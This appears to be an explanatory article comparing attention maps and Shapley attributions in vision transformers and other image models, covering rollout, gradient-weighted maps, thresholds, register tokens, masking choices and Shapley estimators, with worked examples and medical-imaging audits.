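# Do attention maps and Shapley attributions agree in vision models, and what does their disagreement show?

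## What attention maps and Shapley values each measure

Attention maps and Shapley attributions are two ways to explain the output of an image model, a neural network that takes in a picture and returns scores for labels such as "dog" or "malignant". An attention map shows how strongly the model drew on each part of the picture when computing its scores. A Shapley attribution gives each part a number for how much it raised or lowered one score. The two are easy to confuse because software usually draws both as a coloured overlay on the image, but they are calculated very differently. The network produces attention weights internally in a single run, while Shapley values come from running it many times with parts of the image missing and comparing the scores.

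### From patches to a class score

Much of the work on attention in images concerns the vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a network design from machine translation, to images with as few changes as possible. A transformer works on a sequence of vectors. To turn an image into such a sequence, the model first cuts it into a grid of small, non-overlapping square patches. An image $H$ pixels high and $W$ pixels wide, with patches $P$ pixels on a side, gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) describes the typical setting as a 224 × 224-pixel image with 16 × 16-pixel patches, which gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches.

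Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers in all. The network multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to get a fixed-length vector, the patch's token, and adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. It then puts an extra token, called the class token, at the start of the sequence. The class token does not correspond to any part of the image. It starts out the same for every image and collects information as the calculation proceeds.

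The 197 tokens pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in Dosovitskiy and colleagues' Base version. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a small network processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token instead of overwriting it. After the last layer, the classification head takes only the class token and computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A patch can therefore affect a class score only through information that reaches the class token, either directly or through other patches' tokens.

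### Attention weights

The attention step derives three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value (this "value" has nothing to do with Shapley's). To update token $i$, the network compares its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token $j$, and passes the results through a softmax:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and the output for token $i$ is $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, the weighted sum of the value vectors. For example, three tokens with scaled comparison scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights, since the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Attention weights are therefore shares: they cannot be negative, those used for token $i$ sum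 to 1, and one token's weight can rise just because the scores of others fall.

Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, side by side, with separate learned matrices. Base has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so one image produces 144 tables of 197 × 197 weights. An attention map usually starts from the class token's row, with its 196 weights for the patches laid out as a 14 × 14 grid. These weights sum to slightly less than 1 because the class token also gives some weight to itself. If it weighted every token equally, each weight would be about 0.005, which gives a rough idea of what counts as high. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already draw on most of the image while others draw mainly on nearby patches. Because heads differ this much, making a single map requires a choice, such as using only the last layer or combining the layers.

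Models that are not transformers can also have attention weights. In attention pooling, a final step averages the features of many image parts using learned weights. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, designed it for images that have one label and no marks showing which part the label is based on, which is common in medicine. A network first turns each part $k$ into a feature vector $h_k$. A small second network scores each vector, a softmax turns the scores into weights $a_k$ that sum to 1, and the classifier receives the average $z = \sum_k a_k h_k$. The first network can be convolutional, an older kind of image model that slides small learned filters across the picture. Ilse and colleagues hoped the weights would let a system show doctors regions of interest along with the diagnosis. Sybil, a model that predicts lung-cancer risk from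 a single CT scan, has a related design. *Auditing Sybil* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes an attention branch on top of a three-dimensional convolutional network, next to a branch that takes maxima.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953, in game theory, to determine how much each player in a group should get of what the group earns together. For an image model, the players are parts of the image, which can be the 196 patches or larger units such as segments or the nodules in a lung scan. A value function $v(S)$ gives the model's score for one chosen output when only the players in the set $S$ are present. Something must replace the absent players, such as grey, blur or generated tissue.

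Now add the players one at a time, in some order, and note how much the score changes when player $i$ arrives. Do this for every possible order and take the average. That average is the Shapley value of $i$. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, write it in just this way, as a mean over all $n!$ orders of $n$ players. Many orders put the same set $S$ in front of $i$, and collecting them gives the form that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought into wide use in machine learning under the name SHAP:

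$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change that $i$ makes when it joins $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, since there are $|S|!$ ways to arrange those before it and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after.

From the definition follows the sum rule:

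$$\sum_{i} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$$

The Shapley values add up to the score with all players present minus the empty-set score $v(\varnothing)$, which is the score with every player removed. In any one order, adding the players one at a time takes the score from $v(\varnothing)$ to the full score, so the changes sum to the difference between the two. Averaging over orders keeps that sum. Game theorists often set $v(\varnothing)$ to zero, but an image model still returns some score when every part is missing, so the formula has to subtract it. Lundberg and Lee treat it as a base value, to which the attributions are added to get the model's output.

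A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Three patches A, B and C produce these scores:

| Patches present | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Patch C lowers the score by 1 whichever other patches are present, so its Shapley value is −1. Patch B adds 2 if A is present and nothing otherwise. It comes after A in half of the orders, so its value is 1. Patch A adds 2 without B and 4 with it, so its value is the average, 3. The three values sum to 3, which is the full score of 4 minus the empty-set score of 1. The 2 points that appear only when A and B are both present are called an interaction, and the Shapley value splits them evenly between the two patches.

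A method that needs less computation is to remove each patch once from the full image. In this example, the score would fall by 4 without A, fall by 2 without B and rise by 1 without C. Those effects total 5 instead of 3 because the method counts the interaction twice. It can also undercount. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe two parts that carry the same essential information, either of which would be enough. Removing either alone changes nothing, so this method gives both a score of zero, although their Shapley values are equal and above zero.

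Many researchers favor the Shapley value because it is the only way to divide the score that has four basic properties. The values obey the sum rule, a player that never changes the score gets zero, players with identical effects get equal amounts, and a player's value in two combined games is the sum of its values in each. This guarantee applies only once the value function is fixed. It does not cover the choice of players, the replacement for missing parts or the output under study, and changing any of these can change the values. Computing exact values for 196 patches is infeasible because they form about $10^{59}$ subsets, so in practice researchers use estimates.

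### The two side by side

| | Attention weights | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| What they measure | share of each token's information read at one step | average change in a score when a part joins |
| Sign | never negative | positive, zero or negative |
| Sum | 1 | full score minus empty-set score |
| Output they belong to | usually none in particular | one chosen output |
| Cost | one run of the model | many runs with parts removed |

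In *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) distinguish attention, which governs how tokens share information, from Shapley methods, which quantify contributions to the output.

Attention usually gives one map per image, regardless of class. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) studied a breast MRI model that sorts scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and its last-layer attention gives the same map for all three. When Covert and colleagues tested explanations for classes other than an image's true class, they left the entries for attention methods blank because those methods had no separate map for each class. Shapley values are computed separately for each class. If the scores are probabilities, which sum to 1 over the classes whatever patches are present, then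 each patch's Shapley values sum to 0 over the classes, so a patch that raises one class must lower at least one other. The table includes the word "usually" because hybrid methods multiply attention weights by gradients (the sensitivity of one class score to each weight), which produces a map per class.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that attention weights cannot be the Shapley values of any game if one token receives more attention than another. If they were, the sum rule would make a group's payoff the total of all attention weights. Each token that attends to others assigns weights that sum to 1, so adding it raises the total by exactly 1. Its Shapley value must then be 1 however much attention it receives, which contradicts the unequal weights. (A token that attends to nothing adds 0, which gives the same contradiction if it receives any attention.) The argument assumes that the softmax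 recomputes the weights when a token is absent. If one instead freezes the weights and defines a group's payoff as their sum, the Shapley values equal the weights up to scale, as Eggen and colleagues observe of a game of this kind. With raw weights, however, that payoff measures attention rather than the model's score for a class, so the Shapley values still do not attribute the score.

### Why people compare them, and what they can find

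The main reason to compare the two is to check a model before anyone relies on it, especially in medicine. Poolpol and colleagues warn that a reassuring heatmap over a tumour may mislead clinicians, because altering the highlighted area may have little effect on the prediction. Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, concluded from a large set of experiments that the usefulness of attention maps depends on the context. Several teams had validated Sybil on different groups of patients, but Sobieski and colleagues argued that such studies confirm that a model works without showing why, or when it might fail. They audited Sybil and found that some of the image regions its own attention picked out had negative contributions.

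Another reason to compare the two is that an attention map takes almost no computing beyond the prediction itself. If it were a reliable substitute for Shapley values, using it would save a great deal of computing.

Put the two maps over the same image and a region can show one of four patterns of interest:

- attended and positive: high attention weight, and a Shapley value clearly above zero;
- attended and near zero: high attention weight, but hardly any average effect on the score;
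- attended and negative: high attention weight, and a Shapley value below zero;
- unattended but influential: low attention weight, and a Shapley value far from zero in either direction.

The remaining regions are low on both measures, so the maps agree there. Some comparisons cannot distinguish all four patterns. Ranking parts by the absolute size of their Shapley values, as Eggen and colleagues did with words in their tests on text, groups attended-positive and attended-negative regions together. The size of the units also matters, because the Shapley value of a region treated as a single player need not equal the sum of the values its patches would have received separately. And since attention weights vary continuously, researchers must choose a threshold for "attended" before sorting regions into patterns.

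## How an attention map is turned into regions

How researchers reduce the model's many tables of attention weights to a single map affects which parts of the image end up as regions.

### The last layer's map

The simplest map uses only the last layer. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (Brocki, Binda and Chung, 2023) averages the class token's row of attention weights across the heads in that layer. Averaging can hide a head that concentrates on one spot. If one of 12 heads gives a patch a weight of 0.03 and the other 11 give it 0.002, the average is about 0.004, slightly less than the patch would get if attention were spread evenly.

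Software then enlarges the 14 × 14 grid to the size of the image. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) describes a typical procedure. Bilinear interpolation fills in the pixels between patches with weighted averages, and min-max scaling then sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. The scaling removes information about the original contrast, so a nearly flat map with weights from 0.004 to 0.006 gets the same range of colours as one with weights from 0.0001 to 0.2.

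### Attention rollout

By the last layer, a patch's token no longer describes only that patch, because every earlier layer has mixed in information from other tokens. A high last-layer weight may therefore reflect content from elsewhere in the image. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. They developed it for text, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues used it in the original vision transformer paper. It has four steps:

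1. Average the heads in each layer $l$ to get one table of weights, $W_l$.
2. Add the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It stands for the skip connection, which carries each token's old content forward.
3. Divide by 2 so that each row again sums to 1: $A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}W_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I$.
4. Multiply the tables across the layers: $R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$.

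The map is the class token's row of $R$, excluding the class token's own entry. The multiplication adds up all routes from a patch to the class token, with each route contributing the product of the weights along it.

Consider an invented model with two layers and three tokens: the class token, patch 1 and patch 2. In layer 1, every token gives weights of 0.2 to the class token, 0.2 to patch 1 and 0.6 to patch 2. In layer 2, the class token gives 0.2 to itself, 0.5 to patch 1 and 0.3 to patch 2. After steps 2 and 3, the table for layer 1 is

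$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the class token's row in layer 2 is (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). Multiplying that row by $A_1$ gives the rollout values:

- patch 1: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.225
- patch 2: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.375

The remaining 0.4 belongs to the class token. Of the total for the two patches, rollout gives 37.5% to patch 1 and 62.5% to patch 2. Last-layer attention, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, gives the same shares in reverse. The largest term for patch 2, 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, represents information the class token had already received from patch 2 in layer 1, which the last layer's weights leave out.

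Rollout is still an approximation. It assumes that the skip connection always carries half of the information, and it ignores the value vectors and the small networks between attention steps. It also omits the classification head, as Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) point out in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*. For similar reasons, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the tokens change.

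Including every layer also has a drawback. In DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) found that attention in the final layers drifted towards the background, while rollout accumulated noise from the early layers. It proposed multiplying the attention maps from only a selected range of layers, ending with the last.

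### Making the map class-specific

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout, like last-layer attention, does not depend on which class scores highest. Class-specific maps also use gradients, which are positive where a slightly higher attention weight would raise the class's logit and negative where it would lower it.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, multiplied gradients by relevance scores, which they obtained by passing the class score backwards through the network under fixed rules. They kept only the positive products, averaged the heads and then combined the layers. A simpler method from the same group, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), multiplies the gradients by the attention weights themselves.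 As Cui and colleagues write it, the table for each layer is

$$\bar{A}_l = I + \text{mean over heads of } \left[(\nabla A_l)^{+} \odot A_l\right]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and the plus sign means that every negative gradient becomes zero. The tables are then multiplied across layers as in rollout.

Both methods discard negative values before averaging the heads, so a patch can appear to support the class even when the heads cancel out. For example, if the product for a patch is +0.3 in one head and −0.3 in another, the average is 0, but setting the negative value to zero first gives an average of 0.15. Maps made this way also cannot show evidence against a class.

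Cui and colleagues tested keeping the negative gradients. In example photographs of two animals, the signed map was positive on the animal whose class they were explaining and negative on the other. With only one object, the signed maps were hard to interpret. Their explanation is that all 1,000 classes then depend on the same part of the image, so no other region stands out as belonging to a rival class. They also tried the absolute size of each gradient, but those maps did not distinguish between classes. The signs in a signed map need careful interpretation even with two objects, because two negative values along a route multiply to a positive one.

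Class-discriminative attention maps, the method of Brocki and colleagues, avoid that complication by using only the last layer. For each token $T_i$ that enters the last attention step, the score for class $c$ is

$$S_{i,c} = \sum_j T_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial T_{ij}}$$

where $f_c$ is the logit and $j$ runs over the numbers in the token. If the logit depended on the token in a purely linear way, this would be the token's exact contribution. The method keeps the sign, so a negative score marks evidence against the class. Scores were zero wherever last-layer attention was zero, which means that the method still depends on where the last layer attends.

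To test class-specificity, Brocki and colleagues took 1,000 photographs containing several objects and blurred pixels in the order each map ranked them. They measured how much worse the ranking worked when they made the map for the wrong object. The difference was 0 for plain attention, 293 for the simpler Chefer method and 739 for their own method. They also trained a model to classify lung nodules in CT scans as benign or malignant. Its attention maps almost always highlighted the nodule, whatever its class, while the class-discriminative maps divided the same area into positive and negative parts.

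| Map | Depends on the class? | Negative values |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | no | none arise |
| Rollout | no | none arise |
| Chefer and colleagues, both versions | yes | removed before averaging the heads |
| Cui and colleagues, signed version | yes | kept |
| Cui and colleagues, absolute version | hardly | made positive before averaging the heads |
| Class-discriminative attention map | yes | kept |

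### Applying a threshold

Researchers turn a map into regions by keeping the values above a threshold and grouping the remaining pixels or patches that touch. Rajaraman, Zamzmi and colleagues (2022) did this with rollout maps in *Detecting Tuberculosis-Consistent Findings in Lateral Chest X-Rays*. They made a black-and-white image from each map, traced the outline of each connected part and compared the resulting boxes with a radiologist's. Keeping only the pixels highlighted for both of their best models matched the radiologist's boxes better than using either model's map alone. In their audit of Sybil, Sobieski and colleagues also thresholded attention to find regions.

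There are several ways to set the threshold:

- Keep a fixed share of the pixels. Chung and colleagues kept the top 5%, an area equal to about 10 of the 196 patches, and drew the tightest box around them. This rule produces a region even when the map is almost flat.
- Keep a fixed share of the attention. *Teaching Matters* (2022) kept the patches that together held 60% of the total. That takes about 118 patches if attention is even, but only a handful if it is concentrated.
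- Keep values well above the average. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, set the cutoff at the mean plus $K$ standard deviations.

Ayyar and colleagues applied their cutoff to each head separately, so that a strong peak in one head would remain when they combined the heads. On photographs of Mexican buildings, they tried values of $K$ from −0.5 to 2 and generally got the best results between 0.5 and 1. Lower cutoffs kept noise, and higher ones removed useful areas. A class-specific version multiplies the attention weights by signed gradients, but the cutoff then turns every value into 0 or 1, so the final map has no negative values.

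The threshold affects the number of regions as well as their size. Take an invented row of ten patches with these values, scaled so that the highest is 1:

0.1, 0.6, 1.0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1

| Threshold | Number of regions | Patches in each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 4 and 2 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 10 |

As the threshold falls, new regions appear and existing ones grow and merge, so the number of regions goes up and down. If the regions are the players in a Shapley calculation, the threshold determines how many players there are. Two peaks that get separate Shapley values at a threshold of 0.7 share one value with the surrounding patches at 0.45.

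The same threshold can select different shares of the image on different maps. In Brocki and colleagues' measurements, pixels scoring above 5% of a map's maximum covered 44% of the image for last-layer attention, 52% for the simpler Chefer method and 12% for class-discriminative maps, where negative pixels also fell below the cutoff.

### Background patches that draw attention

Some of the brightest spots in an attention map lie on empty background. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced many of these spots to a few tokens with unusually large norms (vector lengths). In the large model DINOv2, about 2% of the tokens had norms roughly ten times those of the others. These tokens appeared around the middle layers, mostly at patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain sky or wall.

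Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens to find out what information they held. The unusual tokens were worse than ordinary ones for predicting the patch's position (23% correct against 42%) and reconstructing its pixels, but much better for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, accuracy was 79% with an unusual token and 17% with an ordinary one. The researchers concluded that the network reuses tokens from uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. When they trained models with a few extra tokens for this purpose, called registers, the unusual patch tokens disappeared and the attention maps became smoother.

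In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of the OpenCLIP model seemed to create these tokens. When they moved the neurons' activity to a randomly chosen patch, that patch became the unusual one and the class token attended to it instead. Moving the activity to an extra token outside the image left classification accuracy unchanged, but switching the neurons off reduced it by about 20%. The model therefore needed the stored information, but not at any particular place in the picture, so a bright spot of this kind is weak evidence of what the image shows there.

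Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed that registers clean up the attention maps of the largest DINOv2 model. In a smaller version, however, they found bright spots at tokens with ordinary norms, so filtering out high-norm tokens would not remove those spots. They also found high-norm tokens in small models, although Darcet and colleagues had linked such tokens to large ones.

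Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that registers treat a symptom rather than the cause. They found that the patch whose token was most similar to the class token lay on the labelled object in 42.7% of images for a standard vision transformer, 41.5% for one with registers, and 68.4% for a convolutional network. This test measures similarity, not attention, so it does not contradict the cleaner attention maps, but it does suggest that information about the object can remain in background tokens after the bright spots have gone. Registers have still become common. For example, *ViT-5* (2026), an updated vision transformer design, includes four by default.

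### Different maps from one model

These choices mean that a model can have several attention maps for the same image. On 256 photographs of birds, *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026) compared rollout and last-layer attention from four models with patch scores learned separately for each model. For a standard vision transformer, the rank correlation with the learned scores (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) was 0.38 for last-layer attention and 0.13 for rollout. Rollout did better on the overlap between the 20 highest-scoring patches, with 0.13 compared with 0.07 for last-layer attention. These differences show that the two attention maps ranked the patches differently.

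Medical images show similar differences. Chung and colleagues checked how often a map's highest point fell inside a box experts had drawn around the disease. For one model that detects colon polyps, the highest point fell inside the box in 36% of images with last-layer attention and 54% with Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method. For a breast tumour detection model, last-layer attention did better, at 52% against 40%.

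## How Shapley values are estimated for image regions

Like attention maps, Shapley attributions depend on choices researchers make before calculating them: which parts of the image to treat as players, what to put in place of a missing part, and how to estimate an average over a huge number of subsets of those parts.

### Players

Besides patches, segments and named objects such as nodules, the players can be single pixels. Segments are irregular areas of similar colour, found by an algorithm such as SLIC. The number of players determines whether an exact calculation is possible:

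| Players | Number | Subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Squares in a 4 × 4 grid | 16 | 65,536 |
| Segments (coarse) | 64 | about 10¹⁹ |
| Patches | 196 | about 10⁵⁹ |
| Segments (fine) | 250 | about 10⁷⁵ |
| Pixels in a 224 × 224 image | 50,176 | about 10¹⁵¹⁰⁴ |

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) used the 4 × 4 grid with a vision transformer, so it could compute exact values and check estimates against them. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) set the number of segments to 250 and had to rely on 5,000 samples per image.

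Shapley values for different kinds of players are not comparable, partly because their scales differ. The sum rule fixes the total, so the average value falls as the number of players rises. If the full score is 8 points above the empty-set score, the average value is 0.5 for 16 squares but about 0.04 for 196 patches. A value of 0.2 would therefore be below average on the first map and well above average on the second.

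The Shapley value of a segment is not always the sum of its patches' values. Suppose a score rises by 6 only when patches A, B and C are all present. Each patch then has a Shapley value of 2, so B and C sum to 4. If a researcher merges B and C into one segment, that segment and A are both essential, and each gets 3. The value of A has risen from 2 to 3, although neither A nor the model has changed. Merging can also hide effects, because two patches that independently contribute +2 and −2 form a segment with a value of 0.

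### Replacements

A convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so any region removed from an image has to be filled in. Common choices are black, grey, the average colour of the dataset, a blurred copy of the region, or content from other images. A generative model can also fill the region with plausible content, such as the lung tissue in the Sybil audit. The choice of fill affects the Shapley values. For example, if a patch shows the fur of a black cat, painting it black changes nothing, so its Shapley value is zero however much the model relies on the fur.

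Unnatural fillings also introduce errors. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16 × 16-pixel patches in photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions were mostly unrelated to the picture. The score therefore reflected the network's response to the black squares as well as the loss of what they covered.

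Jain and colleagues also tested LIME, an attribution method that, like Shapley methods, scores image parts by masking them. They repeated the analysis with eight different colours to fill the masked parts. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked parts agreed between colours hardly more than random rankings would. The network handled missing patches much better after training on images with half the patches removed.

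Shapley values are especially prone to this problem. Their formula gives every subset size the same total weight, as Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) note in *ShapleyOG*. With 196 patches, about half of the weight therefore falls on images with more than half of the patches missing.

Vision transformers can leave out missing patches instead of filling them in, because attention works with any number of tokens. When Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of missing patches from a small vision transformer, its predictions usually remained related to the picture, even when they changed. Covert and colleagues get the same effect by setting each missing token's attention score to a large negative number before the softmax, which makes its weight practically zero.

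In the earlier example with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, masking the first token before the softmax raises the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27, which sum to 1. Masking it after the softmax would leave them at 0.24 and 0.09, which would also shrink the output. Covert and colleagues mask the tokens of missing patches in every layer, so their information cannot reach the class token through other patches.

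Ordinary training uses only complete images, so a model may respond strangely when most tokens are missing. Covert and colleagues removed random patches in several ways and measured how far the predictions moved from those for the full image. Most methods worked well with less than 25% of the patches missing, but only about a quarter of the Shapley weight falls in that range. With more patches missing, the methods worked well only if the model had extra training on partial images. After that training, masking tokens and setting patches to zero gave similar results, so the training mattered more than the choice between the two.

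### Estimators

Permutation sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value most directly. It averages over a random sample of the possible orders rather than all of them, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe. For 196 patches, one order takes 197 runs of the model: one with every patch missing, and one after each patch is added. This gives one noisy estimate for every patch, and the estimates satisfy the sum rule exactly. Halving the typical error takes about four times as many orders.

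KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, treats the problem as a regression. It looks for one number per player such that adding up the numbers of the players present predicts the score as closely as possible:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{S} \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)} \Bigl(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Bigr)^2$$

The regression's sum covers every subset except the empty and full ones, and the fitted values must satisfy the sum rule. Covert and colleagues cite a 1988 result that the best fit over all subsets gives the exact Shapley values for any value function. The regression therefore does not need contributions to be linear, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe SHAP as assuming this.

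In the earlier three-patch example, the Shapley values were 3, 1 and −1. With three patches, all six subsets in the sum have equal weight. The best fit gives exactly the Shapley values, even though it overestimates four of the six scores by 1 point because A and B interact.

In practice, KernelSHAP is fitted to only a sample of the possible subsets of image regions. Paired sampling improves the estimate by also testing each sampled subset's complement, in which the visible regions are hidden and the hidden ones are shown. The Shapley formula gives the scores of a subset and its complement equal and opposite weights for every region, so only the difference between the two scores matters, and paired sampling measures it directly.

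For a vision transformer, Covert and colleagues found that KernelSHAP still needed more than 100,000 model evaluations to converge. On 100 photographs, even with paired sampling, full convergence took between 30 minutes and two hours per image, or roughly 300,000 to 1.2 million evaluations. Many studies use far fewer evaluations. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) used KernelSHAP with 500 masked images per picture as the ground truth for other explanations. Its model had larger patches and therefore fewer players, so the counts are not directly comparable, but sampling noise probably still affected its KernelSHAP maps.

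Newer estimators choose their subsets more carefully. The method of Rundel and colleagues uses earlier scores to choose the next pair of subsets to test. This takes extra computation, but in their tests the method had lower average error than the best non-adaptive methods given the same total time, when each evaluation took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough.

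Gradient-based methods are much cheaper. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image $x'$, such as a black one, and moves in a straight line to the real image $x$. At each point it measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\,dt$$

The attributions add up to the difference between the two images' scores, which resembles the sum rule. The SHAP software package includes a related method that averages over sampled baselines. In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) ran this method with only 20 samples, the package's default.

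Methods such as integrated gradients can give different attributions from Shapley values computed by removing whole parts of the input. Take the function $f = x_1 x_2^2$, with both inputs going from 0 to 1. The output is 0 unless both inputs are present, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Integrated gradients gives 1/3 to the first input and 2/3 to the second, because the output is more sensitive to the second along the path.

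Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, found another difference between integrated gradients and SHAP in simple two-input functions. When they moved a bump in the function across the straight path, integrated gradients changed substantially even though the bump was far from the input they were explaining. SHAP had its own artefacts, patterns aligned with the axes, which weakened when they revealed each input in several steps instead of all at once.

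### The ViT Shapley method

Covert and colleagues designed ViT Shapley to do most of the computing in advance. It combines the token masking described above with two rounds of training.

The first round trains a surrogate, a copy of the classifier that can handle partial images. The researchers mask a random set of patches and train the copy to reproduce the probabilities that the original model gives for the full image. A perfect surrogate would return the original model's average prediction over all images that share the visible patches.

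The Shapley values then describe the surrogate, which can respond differently from the original model. Suppose the original model recognises parachutes only by the canopy. If parachutes often appear against open sky, the surrogate can learn to raise the "parachute" score when only sky is visible, and the sky will get a positive value. Covert and colleagues saw sky highlighted in parachute images and took this as a sign that the classifier tended to rely on such backgrounds, but the surrogate's training could also have contributed. A classifier trained with random masking from the start avoids this ambiguity because it needs no surrogate.

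The second round trains an explainer, another vision transformer that returns a value for every patch and class. Training minimises the same kind of error as KernelSHAP, on random subsets of patches from many images, and never uses correct Shapley values. If the explainer's values do not add up to the required total, a final step spreads the difference evenly over the patches.

Covert and colleagues proved that the explainer's average error is small when its training loss is close to the lowest possible value. That lowest value is unknown in practice, so the proof supports the training method but does not show how accurate a particular map is. To measure accuracy, they compared the explainer's output with converged KernelSHAP estimates. The correlation was nearly 0.8 for the true class and nearly 0.7 on average for the other classes. KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 evaluations to match the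 explainer's accuracy, or about 40,000 with paired sampling.

Training the explainer took about 19 hours on a set of photographs in ten classes and 60 hours on a set of X-rays. After that, producing a Shapley map took about 10 milliseconds, compared with 7 for last-layer attention. Attention therefore has little speed advantage once an explainer is trained, although each new classifier needs its own explainer.

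### What "Shapley-style" covers

*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Shapley-style attribution" for a group of methods that score masked images, and rates their faithfulness as only moderate. Methods with a label like this can calculate quite different quantities.

Some of them measure pairwise interactions, meaning the extra effect of two players together, beyond their separate effects, averaged over the possible sets of other players present. In the three-patch example, the interaction between A and B is 2, whether or not C is present. Ordinary Shapley values split this amount between the two patches, so a map of them does not show that the patches work together.

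One method from Gu and colleagues combines 64 segments into larger groups and tests pairs of groups, because some evidence may support a label only in combination. They write the score as a sum of single, pairwise and higher-order terms. Each single term is the effect of one group on its own, not an average over subsets, so it is not a Shapley value despite the similar notation.

Owen values use a different average from Shapley values. They place players in groups and count only the orders in which members of a group arrive one after another. In the earlier example, the score rises by 6 only when A, B and C are all present. If B and C form a group, four orders remain: ABC, ACB, BCA and CBA. The last player to arrive gets all 6 points, so A has an Owen value of 3 and B and C have 1.5 each, whereas all three had Shapley values of 2.

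Grouping features reduces computation because there are fewer orders to consider. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, give the example of 50 features, which have 2⁵⁰ (about 1.1 × 10¹⁵) subsets. Dividing them into two large groups, each made up of five smaller groups of five features, reduces the number of evaluations to 4,096 by their count.

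Rashid and colleagues give a simple rule for regions that repeatedly split in two. If pixel $i$ is in half $T_1$ of region $T$, and $Q$ is the set of pixels already present, then

$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\, T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q,\, T_1)$$

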